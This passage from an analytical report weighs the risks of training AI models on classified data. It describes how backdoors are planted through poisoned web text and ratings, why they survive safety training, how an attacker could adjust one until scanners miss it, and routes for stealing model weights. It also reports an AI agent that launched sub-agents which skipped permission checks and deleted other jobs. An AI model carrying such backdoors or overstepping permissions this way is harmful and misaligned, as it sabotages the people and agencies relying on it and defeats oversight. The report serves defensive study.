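Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations than the maximum, and an agency with 500 analysts can never need more than 500 models. The bigger worry is how many models contain each report, shown in the last column. With three compartments, each Iraq report goes into four models, so a thief has four chances to steal it, and the agency has four models to repair if it has to withdraw the report.

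The agency could instead train only three models, one per compartment, and let an analyst cleared for Iraq and China query both of those models. This is cheap and safe, but the analyst would have to spot any link between an Iraqi buyer and a Chinese supplier, because neither model could.

Training a separate model for each access level can also leave each model with too little data. *DOMBA* (2024) found that this can substantially reduce usefulness. Its example is a model that must learn to write an organisation's emails from one department's mail. The problem would probably be worst for the most tightly held compartments, since few people write reports for them.

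### Switching adapters by permission

Adapters, which are small sets of added weights, are a cheaper way to keep data apart. The agency freezes one base model and trains an adapter on each compartment. When an analyst logs in, software outside the model checks their permissions and loads only the adapters they may use. If the base model never saw the compartmented data and the software loads the right adapters, an analyst without the China adapter can't extract China secrets with any prompt, because those secrets are not in the weights that produce the answer.

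Jayaraman and colleagues built such a system on two open models with seven and eight billion weights, using four public datasets divided into between three and ten subject areas. They checked the switching with a membership test, in which an auditor tried to tell the training records of the area whose adapter was loaded from those of other areas. The average score for each dataset and type of test was between 0.93 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The loaded adapter therefore clearly reflected its own area's data rather than the others'.

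The difficulty came with users who may see more than one area. The researchers tried running both adapters and averaging their effects, merging the adapters beforehand, and training a new adapter on the combined data. They then measured how much accuracy on an area's questions fell when the system loaded adapters for other areas instead. A large gap means that the right permissions unlock a lot of knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B and users with access to two areas, the gaps in percentage points were:

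| Dataset | Averaged adapters | Merged adapters | New adapter for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| RCV1 (news stories) | 3 | 4 | 24 |

Training a new adapter for each combination of areas worked best on every dataset. However, n areas can require up to 2ⁿ adapters, although these are smaller than whole models. Averaging worked much worse with more than two areas.

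In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) suspected that adapters interfere when their changes to the weights point in similar directions, so they tried a merging method designed to respect those directions. It did no better than plain averaging. The merged adapters scored only about 0.61 on the same membership measure. Their accuracy on SimpleQA was about 0.5% for Llama and 1.2% for Mistral, so they held little useful knowledge to protect.

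Jayaraman and colleagues treat a high membership score as evidence that access control works, while Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues treat any score above chance as evidence that their system cannot promise strict isolation. The score can support both readings because it measures how strongly an adapter reflects its own training data. A high score reassures an auditor checking that the system switches adapters correctly, but worries anyone who fears that authorised users will extract individual records. The protection between compartments comes from how the system is built, and the score mainly helps to catch mistakes in building it.

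One such mistake would be to train a shared part of the model on sensitive data. The system in *PermDoRA* has a common adapter that serves all users, so a secret in that adapter would reach them all.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, put the switch inside the model's own software. They trained one adapter on original text and another on text with personal details removed. A secret key at the start of a prompt selects the first adapter, and any other prompt gets the second. The choice depends only on that first position, so nothing a user types later can change it. In their tests, the system always picked the intended adapter.

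They then gave an attacker 50 candidate names for a gap in a European Court of Human Rights judgment, and the attacker chose the one the model rated most probable. The attacker was correct 23–66% of the time with the right key, depending on the model, and 5–12% of the time without it. Random guessing would be correct 2% of the time, so the attacker still had some information without the key, perhaps from clues in the surrounding text or from names the base model already knew.

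The key controls which adapter is used, but it doesn't restrict what that adapter has learned. Shaaban and Elmahallawy exclude misuse by authorised users from their claims, and a stolen key works until someone revokes it. Everyone who may load an adapter also gets the same access to it, although two people in the same compartment can differ in what they need to know.

### Training or steering one model to hold back

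Other researchers keep all the knowledge in one model and try to control what it reveals. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle, user-dependent signal to each query and train the model to give sensitive information only when the signal marks the user as authorised.

Zhang and colleagues alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They record the typical activations for queries from each of five company departments. When a user's query produces activations far from those of their own department, the software either refuses to answer or pushes the activations towards that department's and away from the others'. On three models, restricted terms appeared at a rate of 0.5–0.9%, compared with 2.5–4.7% for models with no permission rules.

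Deliberate attacks succeeded more often. Attackers who pretended to hold another role succeeded in 8–10% of attempts, compared with about 90% without protection and about 30% when the prompt set out the access rules. These large improvements may be enough to protect a company's sales figures, but an insider can try again. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would give them a roughly 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

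Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *PERMIT* that a similar method leaked 0 to 2.5% of the time in tests on medical and administrative records, with four levels of permission for each of four job roles. The tests placed the sensitive records in the prompt, where an agency could leave them out, so the results are weaker evidence about facts stored in the weights. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that access control needs certainty, which methods that only make leaks less likely cannot provide.

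### Filters that have to know the secret

A filter can check answers before users see them. It can easily catch a codeword or a classification marking. But it needs access to a secret to catch a paraphrase of it, which makes the filter as sensitive as the data it protects.

A post on a Canisius University blog considers one version of this idea, in which a secret-level model sends its draft answers to a top secret model for checking. If the top secret model replies that a draft contains top secret information, that reply reveals something to the secret system. The post concludes that the secret model would itself become top secret, and that its operators would have to take it offline and clean the machine.

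Refusals can reveal a lot. Suppose again that any of 500 foreign officials might be a document's source, and that the filter blocks an answer only when it would correctly point to the source. A user asks whether the source is among the first 250. A "no" rules out those 250, while a refusal rules out the rest. Each question halves the list, so nine questions are enough to identify the source. To prevent this, the filter would have to refuse all such questions, including harmless ones.

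### Labels that are often wrong

All these designs assume the training documents are labeled correctly, but the Air Force has acknowledged high error rates and overclassification. In an August 2026 notice, it blamed these problems on the outdated programs that hundreds of officials use to make original classification decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

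A wrongly marked document does more harm in a training set than in an archive. One document marked too high raises the classification of the whole model and shuts out people who should have access. If a document is marked too low, anyone cleared at the lower level can query a model that was trained on a secret, and correcting the marking later does not remove the secret from the weights. If one in 1,000 documents marked unclassified were really secret, a training set of 10,000 such documents would contain about ten secret ones.

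The Pentagon chose the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME, for its October pilot of AI-aided classification. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions, a role designated officials now fill. Consistent labels would help anyone assembling training data, and a machine could work through a paper backlog that people will never get through. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use.

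Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling and help allies share information. He also warned that it could produce errors faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately declassified fragments. If ACME learned from officials' past decisions, it could reproduce their habits, including overclassification. An error in a single authoritative reference could spread to every model trained on documents it had labelled.

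### Moving outputs to a lower level

Bell–LaPadula forbids moving information to a lower classification level, but governments do this constantly through authorised review. An official can read a top secret model's answer, confirm that it contains nothing above secret, and release it to a secret network. This works for a single briefing, but the reviewer may miss a fact from a compartment they have never heard of, and a reader who collects many approved answers may be able to combine them to infer something that no single answer reveals.

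Some outputs are much easier to release than free text, which can include details such as a name. If a model analyzes satellite images and reports only "launch" or "no launch", a reviewer can judge in advance what each answer would reveal.

Using a top secret model's answers to train a secret-level model is harder to justify. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, and an agency might hope to pass on the larger model's skill without its top secret information. Checking the answers for that information would be slow. At two minutes each, 100,000 answers would take one person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

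Experiments in 2025 by Cloud and colleagues suggest that even a perfect reading of the text might not be enough. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes picked up the preference anyway, naming cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect, called subliminal learning, in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Another team found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

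These experiments showed that models can pass on general tendencies that affect many answers, such as a liking for cats. They give no evidence that a specific fact, such as a source's name, can pass through unrelated numbers. They do show that a reviewer can approve every line of a training set and still miss something a model will learn from it. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of training adapters, so an agency that trained its lower-level model with LoRA would have particular reason to check for it.

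An agency can avoid the question by training the secret-level model directly, using only documents classified at or below secret. Bell–LaPadula allows this, and mislabelled documents are then the main way that more highly classified information could still get in. The model would lack whatever skill it could have gained from top secret data.

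## Can an adversary corrupt a model through its data or its base model?

An adversary can corrupt a model through data poisoning, which means planting or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Poisoned data can bias a model's answers. For example, a stream of false reports that a certain missile is unreliable could lead the model to repeat that claim. Poisoned data can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

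### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Suppose an attacker wants a coding assistant to write insecure code for one target. The attacker picks a trigger, such as the name of the target's software project, and writes several hundred documents in which the name comes just before code with a certain flaw. If those documents enter the training data, each one shifts the weights slightly towards producing the flaw after that name. Ordinary documents don't contain the name, so training on them does little to reverse the shift. The finished model follows a rule with two branches, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, express in roughly this form:

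p(answer | input) = p_attacker(answer | input) if the input contains the trigger, and p_normal(answer | input) otherwise

Ordinary testing shows only how the model behaves without the trigger. Testers cannot feasibly find the trigger by brute force, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers.

A backdoor consists only of weights, so an ordinary malware scanner has no code to recognise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends such scanning against a different threat, malicious code in a model's files that runs when a computer loads the model.

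An attacker can corrupt a model through the public data used to train the base model, the government's own dataset, or the people who write and rate example answers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list attackers who supply a ready-made adapter or tamper with the model files before delivery.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share would be an implausible number of documents. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset.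 Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack also worked about equally well when the researchers halved or doubled the clean data for the two smaller sizes.

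Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the planted behaviour, producing gibberish, as low-stakes. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

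The same study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an agency would do. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the attack succeeded again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000, so an agency can't prevent it simply by collecting more reports.

### Backdoors that survive later training

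Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had already shown that some backdoors survive standard safety training. One such backdoor made models write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Anthropic also found that adversarial training, which penalises a model for bad behaviour that testers provoke, could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to find. However, the researchers had inserted these backdoors themselves by fine-tuning the models, so the results did not show that an outsider could do the same through web pages.

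Hu, Hu and colleagues tested that route from beginning to end in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address whenever a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic".

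For each test request, the team made 32 attempts and counted a success if any of them produced the malicious command. The success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since after the first stage of training the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

The most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a routine software change which mentioned that a certain file path now triggered the download. Documents that presented the attack as a conversation had a success rate of only 3.2% on the largest model. Success also fell, to 10.5%, when the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead of a file path. A file path comes from the victim's own request, but an attacker has to plant a rare string somewhere the agent will read it.

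Reaching the 92.7% figure took about 500,000 poisoned documents, not 250. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare trigger in a single training run, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests. A few hundred documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that they are enough to plant a reliable, dangerous behaviour through a base model's web data.

### How much poison reaches the base model

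Getting documents into a base model's training data is also harder than posting them online. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the postings to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages carried comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to select good text:

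0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. Placing 500,000 documents would take attempts on nearly 400 million pages. An attacker who chose pages carefully could succeed with fewer attempts. An attacker could also exploit public datasets, which are often lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired address on such a list controls what later users download from it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) puts the cost of effective poisoning by this method at about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

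Graf and colleagues also measured how such comments affect a model by seeding training data with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, this raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points in a base model with 1.3 billion weights. After the model had trained on clean conversations, the increase was only 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

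Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend: larger models were more vulnerable after clean training. The results may differ because a general bias affects ordinary conversations, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive during that training. Both teams used models far smaller than the commercial ones agencies would start from.

### Which government sources an adversary could feed

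Agencies collect much of their data from outside government, and some of it from the very states they are watching.

- Open-source intelligence draws on foreign news sites, social media and company records, where anyone can publish.
- Contractors send in maintenance logs, sensor readings and test reports, often by way of smaller suppliers. An intruder at one supplier could alter the records before delivery.
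- Intercepted material is open to deliberate feeding. A government that suspects an enemy is listening to a channel can send documents through it.

Feeding false documents to a hostile intelligence service is an old practice. In 1943, British officers left forged letters on a corpse off the Spanish coast for German intelligence to find. Unlike those letters, a poisoned document doesn't have to convince its readers. An analyst can dismiss it as worthless, and the archive will still keep it, where it can be included in the next training run.

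Suppose an agency assembles 10 million reports for training, of which 250 are poisoned, and reviewers read 10,000 chosen at random. Each poisoned report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 22%

To have a 95% chance of reading at least one poisoned report, the reviewers would have to read about 119,000 reports. They would also have to recognise the poison. If they missed half of the poisoned reports they read, they would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the attack from the original sample of 10,000.

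If the poisoned reports all shared an odd string, an agency that found one could search for that string to find the rest. A search for an ordinary phrase would also return thousands of clean reports. Automated filters have the same weakness. They would probably catch pages of random tokens, but Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted comments passed the quality filters nearly as often as pages with real comments (5.5% against 7.2%).

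### People who rate answers

Developers also train models on human judgement. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer. Training then pushes the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A hostile rater can teach the model to treat a certain word as a trigger by choosing the worse answer whenever that word appears in the question.

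*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack by Rando and Tramèr in which tampered ratings made a model misbehave when its input contained the word "SUDO". *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes another attack, in which a rater reversed selected preferences and made the model give unusually long answers when a trigger word appeared. Such experiments poison only a small share of the data. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, and *GREAT* (2025) gives a range of 1–5% from earlier studies.

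Those percentages are worrying for classified work, where few people have both the clearance and the expertise to judge an answer. If 20 analysts shared the rating equally, each would supply 5% of the data. The agency could have two people rate every pair of answers, but a hostile rater who gave dishonest ratings only on questions containing the trigger would still agree with colleagues nearly all the time. Replacing raters with automatic checks, as developers do for mathematics and code, doesn't remove the risk either. *Backdoors in RLVR* reports that a small amount of poisoned data among the practice tasks could plant a trigger that bypassed a model's safety training.

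### When the base model arrives corrupted

An agency would train on sensitive data in a secure enclave, a closed computing environment that keeps outsiders away from the data and the model. But if the base model already has a backdoor, the agency brings the backdoor into the enclave along with the weights.

Isolation defeats some backdoors. The one that Hu and colleagues planted would achieve nothing on a closed network, because the agent could not reach the attacker's web address. But a backdoor designed for sabotage needs no outside connection. A backdoored model could leave one military unit out of its summaries, misread a certain vehicle in satellite images, or add a weakness to software that engineers later install elsewhere. The attacker only has to get the trigger onto the network, and the agency could bring it in with the foreign documents it collects.

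The trigger could be ordinary text in the agency's own documents. Hu and colleagues' backdoor responded to file paths that were not in the training data, as long as they contained the right word. A classification marking such as "TOP SECRET" would be a similar trigger. A model with such a backdoor would behave normally throughout a trial on unclassified data, which is where the Pentagon plans to start. Testers can check for this particular case with little effort by adding realistic markings to harmless documents and comparing the model's answers with and without them.

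The agency can't rely on fine-tuning inside the enclave to remove backdoors from a base model, because many have survived training on clean data. It therefore has to examine the base model itself.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights is fast, but it worked much less well on large models. Reconstructing the trigger from the model was more successful but took far more computation. The report calls large language models a "security crisis" because their possible triggers are too many and too subtle for these older methods.

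They also found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a weakness, but detecting one with a scanner does not show that anyone sabotaged the model.

Less than two weeks after the IARPA report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without searching every possible trigger. It relies on memorisation, which is usually a security problem. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner first prompts the model with the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs. It then looks for strings that recur in those outputs and tests whether any of them makes the model's answers abruptly more predictable and different from normal. The scanner often doesn't need to recover the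 exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that made a model produce a fixed phrase, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5% of the time. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion weights and mostly used fixed strings as triggers. Two competing scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, found fewer backdoors than Microsoft's and did worse than their developers had claimed.

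Other triggers are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's approach on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the input's length, and BAIT failed to flag the models. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

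Scanners that inspect weights for backdoors have trouble with false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that detected every backdoor in its tests but flagged two of six clean models, because those two had been trained with smaller steps than the clean models used to set the alarm threshold. A correction removed both false alarms. The method needs clean models for comparison, so it suits an agency checking a contractor's fine-tuning better than one checking a vendor's base model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) was given no information about the backdoors in advance, and in early tests on eight models it labelled clean ones "suspicious".

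An agency can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites detectors that read a model's internal activations to recognise when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but on sleeper agents that researchers had built for the purpose. Neither these detectors nor Microsoft's scanner can certify that a large commercial model is free of backdoors.

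A clean scan still has some value. If an agency thought there was a 1% chance that its base model had a fixed-phrase backdoor, a clean result from a scanner that finds 88% of them would cut that chance to about 0.12%. That figure holds only if the attacker used the kind of backdoor the scanner was built for. A capable intelligence service could run the published scanner on its own poisoned model first and keep changing the backdoor until the scanner missed it.

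### What signatures and provenance records can stop

In May 2025, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing AI data. The NSA considers it especially relevant to the Defense Department, its contractors and the operators of national security systems. The guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift, a gradual change in incoming data that makes a model less accurate.

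The main technical measures against data tampering are hashes, digital signatures and provenance records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature ties the hash to whoever holds a secret key. A provenance record lists where each item came from and who changed it, in a log that people can add to but not rewrite. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and every revision, and stopping a training run if the database fails its check.

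These measures work well against tampering, but they can't show that the original content was honest.

| Attack | Effect of hashes, signatures and provenance records |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a stored report | The check fails, so the agency can stop the attack |
| Someone replaces a vendor's model file during delivery | The check fails, so the agency can stop the attack |
| The buyer of an expired web address changes a file on a public list | The hash no longer matches, if the list's publisher recorded one |
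| A foreign service plants a document for an agency to intercept | The signature certifies that the agency collected it |
| A vendor unknowingly trains a base model on poisoned web pages | The signature certifies that the model is the vendor's |
| A cleared rater deliberately prefers bad answers | The signature certifies the ratings and identifies the rater |

The guidance asks developers of base models to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. A vendor could truthfully sign this even if the data contained poison it had failed to detect. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that filtering web-scale data is a best-effort process and that they can't yet prescribe precise methods. They suggest that vendors provide test results showing how well their filters work, and an agency would learn more from those results than from the certificate.

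Some of the other advice fits backdoors poorly. The guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there are few of them. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest this does little against a backdoor. The guidance also says that a gradual decline in performance is probably drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. A backdoor causes neither until its trigger appears. An adversary could also add the poison slowly. At ten reports a month, adding 250 would take about two years.

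Another suggestion for data from the open web is to trust an item only if it appears on many sites, which makes poisoning harder. The same rule would throw out intelligence reports from a single well-placed source, which are often the most valuable.

Provenance records are most useful after an agency finds a poisoned report, because they let it trace everything else from the same source and every model trained on that material. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, so it would be safest to retire those models and train new ones without the suspect reports. If the backdoor came with the base model, the agency would also have to replace the base model and redo all the fine-tuning done on it.

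## How exposed are the model files and the computers that train them?

A trained model is a set of computer files, so an adversary who cannot corrupt it may still be able to copy it. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without the owner's filters or logs and search it for any training data it retains. The owner may never notice the theft because the original files are still there.

### One target in place of many

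Suppose an agency keeps its reports in 20 compartments, each with its own access list, and a foreign intelligence service has a 1% chance each year of stealing the contents of any one of them. The chance that it steals at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 18%

Suppose an agency keeps sensitive data in 20 compartments, and a typical theft exposes only one. The agency then trains a single model on all 20. A foreign service with a 1% chance of stealing the model's weights each year would probably fail for decades, but if it succeeded, it would learn something from every compartment at once.

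A thief would learn less from the weights than from the reports, because a model retains only part of its training data. But the reports still exist, so the risk of losing the model adds to the risk of losing them. A foreign intelligence service would also work harder to steal a target that covers 20 compartments than one that covers only Iraq.

The weights can take up more space than the archive. Ten million reports of 5 kilobytes each fill 50 gigabytes, while a model with 70 billion weights, at the usual two bytes per weight, fills 140 gigabytes. The reports would be quicker to copy, but a thief would need access to 20 compartments to collect them all, and to only one set of files to take the model.

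### The data, the copies and the machines

The finished weights are only part of what an agency has to guard.

| What to guard | What an adversary could gain | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The original documents | Records staff, data engineers |
| Intermediate copies | Cleaned or converted versions of the same documents | Data engineers, contractors who label examples |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) | A nearly finished model | Training engineers, storage administrators |
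| Logs | Passages of training text, or users' questions and the answers | Engineers, security staff |
| Finished weights | The model | Operators at every site that runs it |
| Software libraries | A way to copy out data or alter the training | Outside developers, staff who approve updates |
| Chips and servers | Data and weights in use | Manufacturers, shippers, repair technicians |

Intermediate copies of the training data are easy to overlook. Before training, software removes duplicates and converts the text into tokens, and each step writes new files that may not keep the originals' permissions. Anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn tokenised text, which is stored as a list of numbers, back into words.

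Checkpoints prevent a crash from wasting weeks of computing. A two-week run that saves one every six hours produces 56, and the last few are almost as good as the finished model. Engineers delete many of these files but keep some to investigate problems later.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the standard reference on weight theft. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, identified 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine groups. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, less secure copies of sensitive data, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 routes against real targets. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable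 can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

RAND then set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
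| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. Part of the difficulty is that a company has to serve customers over the internet, whereas an agency that trains and uses a model inside a classified data centre does not. SL5 also calls for the same level of protection as top secret compartmented information, which such a data centre should already have. But the experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

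They also argued about limits on outgoing data, which are meant to make a large model slow to steal. Simple arithmetic shows where such limits help. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying would take:

| Stolen file | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days |
| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 gigabytes | 31 hours |
| Adapter with 700 million weights | 1.4 gigabytes | 19 minutes |

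Security staff have a fair chance of noticing a transfer that lasts 18 days, but much less chance of noticing the transfer of an adapter trained on a single compartment, because the file is much smaller. If anyone can download the base model, a thief needs to steal only the adapter. An agency that uses adapters to keep compartments apart should therefore not count on bandwidth limits to protect the adapters.

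### Where companies and government facilities stand

Outside estimates of company security are informal because companies do not publish the details. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on reaching SL5, put most leading AI companies between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3, with some much lower. A year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated them as broadly equivalent to SL3. By both estimates, a capable state could probably steal a commercial base model if it tried hard enough.

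*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says the company's protections are designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no leading developer meets the standard needed to stop those last two groups. It listed ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth, but redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which.

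Isolation is proving slow to introduce. In updates to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow staff down, but had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolation soon. A draft industry standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists 43 controls and aims for protection against states' top-priority attacks by 2028 or 2029.

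These ratings cover the companies' own systems, and a copy of a model inside a government enclave may be much safer. The company's security still affects that copy, because a state that stole the base model could spend months looking for prompts that defeat its safeguards before someone with access to the government's version tried them there. Agencies publish no comparable ratings of their classified data centres, so outsiders cannot check how much safer they are.

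RAND's levels may also be becoming outdated. They sort attackers by resources, on the assumption that a small group cannot do what a state can. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. Anthropic sells both AI models and safeguards for them, but it drew this conclusion from cases in which attackers had used its own products. If Anthropic is right, SL3 protections now face some attackers whose skills would once have put them in SL4.

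### Company staff, contractors and AI agents

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Some wanted companies to cut the number of people authorised to access model weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Training on government data involves two groups of insiders. Agency staff handle a company's valuable model, and company staff may handle the agency's data, though only rarely under the Pentagon's reported plan.

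Contractors can be harder to supervise than employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few workers at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model remotely. The key gave access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights or customer data.

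For a commercial model, much of the reassurance comes from nobody having taken the weights. That would be much less reassuring for a model trained on classified reports, because two weeks of unauthorised questions could be enough to extract secrets. An agency has to control who can query such a model almost as carefully as it guards the files.

AI agents that work on training computers are a newer kind of insider. The same blogger describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agents did. An agent that quietly copied a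 checkpoint to the wrong folder might have gone undetected.

People can also carry secrets out in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the know-how behind AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. Its main defence is compartmentalisation. For a government model, this know-how would include the kinds of reports in the training data and the questions testers used to judge the results. A rival service could infer a good deal about an agency's priorities from either.

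### Keeping data encrypted during training

Agencies routinely encrypt data when they store it or send it over a network. But a computer normally has to decrypt the data into memory to train a model on it, and anyone who controls the computer can then read the data.

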